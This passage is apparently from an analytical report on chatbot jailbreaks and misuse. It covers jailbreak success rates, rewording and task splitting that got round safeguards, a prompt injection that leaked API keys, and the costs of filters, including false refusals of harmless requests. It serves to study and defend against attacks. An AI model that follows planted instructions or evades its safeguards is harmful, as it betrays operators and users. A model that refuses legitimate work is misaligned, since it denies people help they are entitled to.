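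*PrompTrend* (2025), a more recent study of jailbreaks posted in online communities, reports much lower success rates: 2.8 percent for those from Discord, 2.1 percent for those from Reddit and 1.3 percent for those from the code-sharing site GitHub. The two studies used different models and tests, so the gap doesn't measure how much safeguards improved. But the low rates suggest that a jailbreak copied at random in 2025 would usually have failed.

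Amateurs also don't seem to be inventing ever more elaborate methods. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary conversations and that their complexity stayed within limits over time. The paper presents this as a sign that safeguards are improving, but it could equally mean that simple attempts still work often enough that people don't bother with complicated ones.

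### Whether developers learn from play

Amateur discoveries improve safeguards only if they reach the developer and the developer blocks more than the published prompt. An announcement crediting hobbyists with a particular fix would be the clearest evidence that this happens, but such announcements are hard to find. OpenAI did add protections after Mindgard's findings about disturbing images became known, but Mindgard's researchers are professional chatbot testers, not amateurs.

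There is some indirect evidence that posting jailbreaks helps developers. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71 percent of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10 percent of the time. They infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. If OpenAI built it from published jailbreaks, the people who posted them helped, but outsiders can't check this. Light rewording was enough to get round the safeguard, raising the success rate of the most effective prompts from 47.7 to 85.7 percent.

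Some people on Discord also asked others to keep certain prompts off public platforms so that the developer wouldn't detect them. One family of prompts took more than 100 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and the prompt-sharing websites. The prompts that a developer can find most easily may therefore come from the people who care least about keeping them working.

Developers can also learn by watching how people misuse their products. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes its experience with GPT-3, an earlier model that it opened to outside developers in 2020. OpenAI had prepared mainly for propaganda and malicious software. It limited the length of replies because it expected people to generate long misleading articles, but found that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking.

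OpenAI stopped hundreds of people who were misusing GPT-3, many of them for purposes it hadn't expected to be so common. It changed its detection after finding spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Some of the role-players may have been amusing themselves, so OpenAI may have learned something from play. But it seems to have done so by monitoring its own service, which would have worked even if nobody had posted a jailbreak.

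### What harmful users asked for

Criminals have little use for even a working jailbreak if they can get what they want by asking. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu et al., 2024) analysed 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used the systems' ordinary capabilities, for example to clone a politician's voice or fill a website with invented news. The rest were attacks on the AI systems themselves, mostly demonstrations by researchers.

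Outside research, Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on AI systems. One was a tool artists could use to make their pictures damage any model trained on them without permission. The other was a chatbot its makers offered without the usual content restrictions. All the jailbreaks and prompt injections in their collection came from research.

The most common aims were influencing public opinion (27 percent), making money from products and services (21 percent) and fraud (18 percent). Marchal and colleagues call these shares of cases, but they calculated them from 249 uses of particular tactics, and one case could involve several tactics.

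News reports tend to show what somebody made but not how they got the system to make it. A journalist who sees a fake photograph of an explosion usually can't tell whether its maker had to get past a filter. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that there may have been more jailbreaks than the media reported. Many of their cases also involved pictures, sound or video, so the nine-in-ten figure is only a rough guide to chatbots that produce text.

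Developers can see the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that posed as law firms offering to recover money for victims of earlier scams. The group most often asked for translations of messages to and from its targets. A second scam network ran a fake dating agency and also asked for help with its website, its accounts and its staff reports. One scam worker OpenAI identified asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

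A request to translate a polite letter from a lawyer looks the same whether or not the lawyer exists. It needs no jailbreak, and a developer could block all such uses only by also refusing many honest customers. But some of the group's other requests were more suspicious, such as those for fake bar association membership cards, which OpenAI's models also produced.

Anthropic's most recent account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes cases where Claude's safeguards blocked some of the work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks, many of which looked like ordinary web development. Claude also refused requests for profiles of people and for propaganda from two groups linked to Iranian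 security agencies, but it helped with much of their surveillance software.

Hiding the purpose of a request is a jailbreak, by the definition used here, if it gets the chatbot to do something its rules forbid. But it has little in common with the prompts that people post for fun, most of which try to persuade the model to ignore its rules. The Iranian user didn't need to do that, because the model lacked the facts it needed to apply them. Blocking every jailbreak on Reddit would do little to stop this kind of concealment.

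The share of all misuse that needed no jailbreak can't be determined. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones, and developers may never notice a user whose requests always look innocent. But the evidence does suggest that a good deal of serious misuse needs no jailbreak and that much of the rest depends on concealment.

The best evidence that criminals use publicly known methods involves prompt injection. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then revealed its API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The criminal then used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in four days.

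Marchal and colleagues had found this kind of attack only in research demonstrations. Enthusiasts had been showing off prompt injection in public since 2022, so the criminal may have learned from them. But security researchers had also published a great deal about it, and Anthropic gives no indication in its account of where the idea came from.

### Fraud with and without a filter

Money is the oldest of these motives, shared by the spammers who reworded advertisements to get past filters and the Cambodian groups now. But the AI system's role has changed. Fraudsters have to get past a spam filter to reach their victims, whereas they more often use a chatbot for work they would otherwise have to pay an assistant to do.

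A chatbot that refuses to help a scam protects victims less than a filter that blocks the scam's messages, unless the scam can't operate without the chatbot. Suppose a scam earns $1,000 a day and pays a translator $30 a day. If a filter blocks all its messages, the scam loses $1,000 a day. If a chatbot could translate the messages for $1 a day but refuses, the scam keeps paying the translator, which costs it only $29 a day more.

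OpenAI divides a scam into making contact, stirring up emotion and extracting money. ChatGPT helped the fake dating agency with all three, but OpenAI thinks the agency's success depended heavily on targeted advertisements. Messages from the scammers suggest they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes criminals adding AI to their existing methods to work faster and make fewer mistakes.

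The saving can be much larger in hacking, where skilled labour is expensive. In October 2025 OpenAI still saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). But in August, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had described a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that individuals had attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier.

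In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse. They scored each account on the threat its user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage. In the year to March 2026, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half to 56 percent in the second.

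Some of this rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues note. They also chose accounts for which they had enough detail, and their score measures how concerning a case is, not how much damage it did. Still, the accounts show that many people with serious aims use the products. Four fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, a tool that can write and run programs, which is very different from playful misuse such as asking a shop's chatbot for a rude poem.

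Access to a powerful model is now also worth stealing. Anthropic found criminals stealing API keys from its customers and selling them or using them for further attacks. The owner of a stolen key pays for the attack and may also get the blame. Spammers had much less reason to steal access to a filter, since they couldn't use it to do their work.

### What a forbidden reply adds

*Marginal risk* is the harm a chatbot adds beyond what people could already do without it. For a single reply, it is

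(chance of harm with the reply − chance without it) × size of the harm.

Developers often call the difference a model makes *uplift*. Anthropic uses the term for how much more harm a person caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Measuring uplift requires an estimate of what the person would have done without the model, which is rarely clear from the conversation.

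In one of OpenAI's cases, for example, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. If so, a plan from ChatGPT might have added little. It could still have made the campaign more effective, so the marginal risk wasn't necessarily zero.

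A reply may also break the rules and be useless. Shen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question, for example by giving specific steps for a crime rather than a general description. This test excludes vague replies but doesn't establish that the steps would work. Some popular jailbreaks told the model to make something up if it didn't know the answer. Invented answers are fine for a joke, but a criminal who follows them may lose time and money, which would make harm slightly less likely.

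Counts of jailbreaks overstate the danger because they include both wrong replies that only look dangerous and correct ones that the user could easily have found elsewhere.

### Novices in a laboratory

An experiment can measure the difference directly by giving some people a language model and others only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly chose 77 to have access to both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had access only to the internet.

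The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested how useful the answers were, not how strong the safeguards were.

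Four of the people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) of those who had only the internet. With so few successes, the true success rate with the models could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people who had the models were more likely to reach the step than those without them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. But the models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

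Language models help people much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The two results are compatible because a model can supply a correct answer in text, but a beginner still has to handle the equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why.

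The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones, and no comparable trial of the newer models seems to exist. The trial also tested only novices. Guru and colleagues write that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities "at a level approaching the most skilled human researchers". A model like that could greatly help a government's hackers, who already have the skills and equipment to act on its answers.

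Well-resourced groups are already getting help from weaker models. Anthropic describes a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence that used Claude to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security products detected it. Anthropic found no hacking of this kind with its Mythos models and says those models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful work. The criminal who attacked AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

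The same proportional help adds far more expected damage when the attacker was already more likely to succeed. Suppose that an attack would cause $10 billion in damage, and that a forbidden reply makes any attacker 20 percent more likely to carry it out. Raising a novice's chance from 0.001 to 0.0012 percent adds $20,000 in expected damage, while raising an expert group's chance from 1 to 1.2 percent adds $20 million. One forbidden reply to the expert group therefore adds as much expected damage as 1,000 replies to different novices.

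Such a group has the least need of a jailbreak that somebody posted for fun, because it can pay its own people to look for one and keep what they find secret. Novices are more likely to depend on public jailbreaks, but in the laboratory trial the chatbot's answers didn't clearly help them finish the work. Both points weaken the link between play and the most serious misuse, at least where the work requires hands-on skill. The link may be stronger in hacking, because a model that can write and run programs does much of the work that a novice couldn't do alone.

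## Narrower interfaces and changed incentives: what they achieve

If freeform input and output make chatbots riskier, restricting what users can enter and what the chatbot can produce should reduce the risk, and there is fairly good evidence that it does. If attackers' motives matter too, changing what they gain or lose should reduce the number of attempts, but there is very little evidence for this.

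Stanley and Lettie (2024) listed 30 measures in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, written for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. They started from 52 incidents in a public database of AI failures, including Tay, the one-dollar car and DPD's swearing bot, and sorted the incidents into ten kinds of risk. They linked a measure to a risk if they found someone using it for that purpose or could explain to each other why it might help. The list therefore shows what an operator could try, but not how well any measure works.

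### Menus and approved answers

Suppose the shop replaces its chat window with four buttons, for tracking an order, returning an item, asking about delivery and reaching a person. Customers can't type anything, and the bot shows only text that the shop's staff wrote. Nobody can make it produce a rude poem or manipulate it with an instruction planted in a product page, because it doesn't use a language model. The staff's text can still contain ordinary mistakes, and an employee may well have written the misleading sentence from Air Canada's chatbot in advance.

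A menu can't help a customer whose problem isn't on it. Stanley and Lettie cite researchers who had trouble showing that older chatbots, which choose among prewritten answers, were any better than a page of frequently asked questions. A hypothetical shop might get 10,000 enquiries a month and spend $5 in staff time on each one its bot can't resolve. If a menu resolves 70 percent and a generative chatbot 90 percent, the menu costs the shop $10,000 more a month. If each chatbot mistake costs $800, roughly what Air Canada had to pay, the chatbot would have to make more than 12 mistakes a month for the menu to be cheaper.

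The shop can also let customers type freely and restrict only the replies. A language model reads the question and picks one of, say, 200 approved answers, which makes it a classifier with at most 7.6 bits of output per reply. An attacker can still make it pick the wrong answer, but only one that the shop has approved. That can cost the shop money if, for example, a customer who has 30 days to get a refund receives the answer meant for customers who have 90.

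Stanley and Lettie list several compromises. The model can help staff write answers before the launch and not be used after it, or the bot can use approved text only for questions where a mistake would be expensive. They warn that an operator may struggle to identify all these questions in advance. The model can also translate approved answers or adapt their style, but then the shop is again sending text nobody has checked.

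The list doesn't link approved answers to preventing unintended deals, which seems to be an oversight. A car dealer's bot limited to approved sentences couldn't have agreed to sell a Tahoe for a dollar unless the dealer had written that reply.

### Replies with set fields

A third design has the model fill in a form. If a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the model enters the order number, "return" as the type of request and "damaged" as the reason. Ordinary software then checks that the order belongs to this customer, looks up the return deadline and inserts it into an approved sentence. The model can't invent a deadline, because the form has no field for one.

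The form also has no field for the holiday, so the customer may get a correct answer that ignores half the problem. An attacker may still get the model to enter "damaged" for a working kettle, just as a hidden sentence in a CV could turn a fail into a pass. The protection also depends on limiting every field to set values. If the software copies a free-text comment from the model into the reply, the output is freeform again. The case for set fields rests on straightforward reasoning about how such software works, not on trials with attackers.

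### Topic limits

Many operators let users type anything and the model reply in any words, and use the system prompt to tell the model which subjects to discuss, so the limit depends on the model's judgement. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 21 single-purpose bots, such as a bank's assistant, and asked them three kinds of question: relevant ones, exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions disguised to look relevant. The table shows the results in English for three leading models of the time.

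| Model | Relevant questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |

Smaller models were often much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused only 37 percent of the disguised questions. When the researchers added a reminder of the system prompt after each question, it refused 94 percent, but the share of relevant questions it answered fell from 97 to 57 percent. The same reminder raised GPT-5's refusal rate for disguised questions to 73 percent and hardly changed the share of relevant questions it answered. A strict limit therefore makes some models less useful than others. Developers have since replaced all of the models tested.

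One failure can also lead to others. A personnel department's bot built on Llama 3.3 normally refused 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions, but only 53 percent immediately after answering a disguised one. This gives some support to limiting session length, a measure on MITRE's list, because a new conversation removes the earlier failure from the model's input.

Training can also limit which requests a chatbot answers. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) found that simple training on examples worked best when the irrelevant requests in the examples were diverse. When they were less diverse, a method called circuit breakers, which disrupts the internal states that lead to unwanted replies, did quite well.

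A topic limit may stop people from getting free computer code, which costs the shop about a cent each time, but it doesn't prevent false promises on permitted subjects. Lei and colleagues argue that a bot which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and could be open to expensive failures like Air Canada's. However, the airline's customer asked about refunds, which the bot was meant to handle, and buying a car is the main topic at a car dealer's.

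Restricting a bot to approved sources helps more with such promises. *Prompt Engineering a Schizophrenia Chatbot* (2024) describes a health-information bot with a filter that checks its replies. Unsupported statements occasionally got through, partly because the rules about the bot's scope were ambiguous. The designers let it state basic facts, such as the benefits of walking, without a source, but thought it should do little more than recite its sources when asked about stopping medication. Similarly, a shop could let its bot talk freely about kettles but restrict it to approved text on refunds.

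### Filters and the return of evasion

A filter reads the customer's message, the bot's reply or both, and blocks what it classifies as forbidden. Other customers can still have open-ended conversations, so a good filter reduces the chatbot's usefulness less than a menu does. But a filter is itself a classifier that returns either "allow" or "block", so it brings back the older problem of evasion. The attacker needs an exchange that makes the chatbot do what the attacker wants and that the filter wrongly allows.

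A filter on replies also brings back something like the spammer's old constraint. Just as a spammer can't disguise an advertisement so heavily that readers miss the point, a jailbreaker can't use a reply so disguised that it no longer helps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two attacks, of a kind that had got past Anthropic's earlier filters, degraded a model's answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that damage the answers less.

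Many newer filters are language models themselves, so an attacker can aim a prompt injection at the filter as well as the chatbot.

### One forbidden behaviour

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether existing defences could enforce even the single rule that a model must not help anyone make a bomb. Under their narrow definition, a reply broke the rule only if it contained accurate, specific details that went well beyond Wikipedia, were not already in the user's message and would enable a middle-school student to build a lethal device. People judged the replies, which avoided relying on a judge with the same blind spots as the filter.

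The researchers compared four kinds of defence:

- the standard safety training of seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI;
- extra training that taught GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 known attacks;
- five existing classifiers that read the reply, or the reply together with the user's message;
- a classifier of their own, which read both and worked through a checklist.

Every defence failed against at least one kind of attack. Including a larger share of attacks in the extra training made the model more robust, but it also refused more harmless requests. The researchers' own classifier did best on many of the tests. In a public challenge, people got past it only six times in more than 3,000 attempts, but one of 321 jailbreaks from earlier collections got past it consistently.

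Under the study's strict standard, a trained model counted as failing if any attack worked, and a classifier counted as failing if catching every successful attack would have meant refusing more than 5 percent of ordinary requests. The attackers could also read the defences' instructions, which outsiders normally can't, and the models date from 2024. So the study doesn't establish how often a current filter fails in use.

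It shows that a narrow rule isn't the same as a narrow interface. Users could still type anything, and the rule still allowed the model to write anything except bomb instructions. The precise definition of a bomb made failures easier to recognise but didn't prevent them, whereas a menu prevents them and needs no such definition.

### False refusals and running costs

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the drawbacks of filters. The company's first filters, described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier for messages and another for replies. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also required 23.7 percent more computing and raised the refusal rate in real conversations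 by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, few enough to be due to chance.

The second generation needs much less computing because it doesn't examine every exchange equally closely. A simple check on the model's internal states runs on all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the message. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real Claude traffic from December 2025 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1 percent extra computing.

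Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent figure as refusals of harmless queries and as an 87 percent drop from the first generation. But the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower. The improvement may also be smaller than 87 percent, because the paper's comparison gives 0.073 percent for a system of the earlier type.

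A rate of 0.05 percent still means 500 refusals in a million queries, and they probably aren't spread evenly across users. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening biological sequences for hazards, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 percent, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none. The figures don't separate the models' refusals from a filter's, but a biologist could be refused much more often than the average customer.

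OpenAI has been less precise about how much computing power its safeguards need. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a specialised chip, the company says that the monitoring it added for when its Astra model uses tools takes significant computing power. That monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model, so the amount isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

How much protection did the cheaper filters provide? Testers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier type of system. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 flaws on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would have been

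e^−3.7 × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

The count of flaws is therefore good evidence that serious flaws are rare in both systems, but on its own it is weak evidence that the new one is more robust. The filters also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they wouldn't block a rude poem. A filter for false refund promises would need access to the shop's refund policy.

### Paying people to report flaws

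MITRE's list includes red-team testing but not rewards for outsiders, legal protection or bans. Most of its measures change what the chatbot can do or how people use it, rather than attackers' motives.

A *bug bounty* pays people who find a flaw and report it privately to someone who can fix it. Like a public contest, it offers recognition without embarrassing the company. In Anthropic's first bug bounty for its filters, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

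In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of an improved version to the public for a week. It drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed all eight levels. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of testing, and published the winners' names. It announced the prize money only on the third day, so anyone who joined before then was willing to try without it.

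There is evidence that rewards and recognition attract skilled testers and produce useful findings, but no comparable evidence that they reduce attacks elsewhere. Nobody knows how many of the 339 participants would otherwise have attacked a real product, or how many later did so.

Rewards may create attackers. In the earlier model of when people try an attack, a $20,000 prize adds $2 to the value of an attempt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, which is more than enough to justify a minute's typing. The extra attempts do little harm in a demonstration built to be attacked, but participants can use what they learn on other chatbots. Someone who could earn more than $20,000 by using a flaw has no financial reason to report it. Rewards should therefore work best on people who would otherwise have posted a screenshot of the flaw.

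### Legal protection for testers

Payments do little to encourage testers who fear a lawsuit. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop recounts. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a framework that extends this idea to AI by giving companies a standard way to authorise good-faith testing and protect testers (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne makes its money from such testing, so it has a commercial interest in more of it.

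Outside researchers do seem to need such protection. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, summarised an assessment of seven leading AI developers, none of which comprehensively protected them. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the same proposal, the speaker said that researchers without connections to the big laboratories feared losing their accounts and perhaps future jobs.

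These accounts support the claim that a lack of protection discourages honest testing. Whether protection leads to more reports or fewer public stunts can still only be inferred. Protection can't do much about people who never meant to report anything.

### Bans and account limits

The risk of losing an account raises the expected cost of an attempt. If an attempt carries a 1 in 20 chance of losing an account worth $20 to its owner, the expected cost is $1. That would deter the person from the earlier example who gets 50 cents' worth of fun from trying, but not a criminal who expects to make $1,000. This risk may also fail to deter playful users of a shop's chatbot, because they usually have no account to lose.

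OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a milder range of responses. The company may warn the user, block the reply or prevent the user from sharing the conversation, and it bans accounts for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances". Preventing sharing is meant to limit the audience, but users can still take screenshots. OpenAI gives no figures on whether these measures reduce attempts, so their deterrent effect remains a plausible guess. Limits also inconvenience honest users. Stanley and Lettie warn that access controls, such as age checks, add steps for everyone and that some people will get round them.

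A better argument for bans is that they would leave even a determined criminal less time to search for flaws. Anthropic notes that in a real product, unlike in its demonstration, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off its filters and update the filters if it found a flaw. But honest testers also set off filters repeatedly, and banning them will drive away people who would have reported flaws. A company can reduce this problem by giving testers separate accounts or authorising them in advance, though this helps only people who ask first.

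### Fewer refusals and duller ones

An operator can also remove some of people's reasons to attack the chatbot. The records of story requests suggest that refusing fewer harmless requests would prevent some attacks. That evidence is indirect, and nobody seems to have reduced mistaken refusals and then counted attacks. The measure is still worth taking because it helps honest customers even if it doesn't prevent attacks.

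The case for plain refusals rests only on reasoning. A bot that refuses with a joke or in the voice of a character gives people something to quote and a persona to break, while a short, neutral sentence offers very little of either. A short refusal could also annoy the customer, and Stanley and Lettie advise explaining why the bot rejected the request and what the person can do next. The shop's bot could answer a demand for a rude poem by saying that it only deals with orders and returns, and giving the customer service number. A customer service number was one of the things DPD's customer had wanted before he started asking for jokes.
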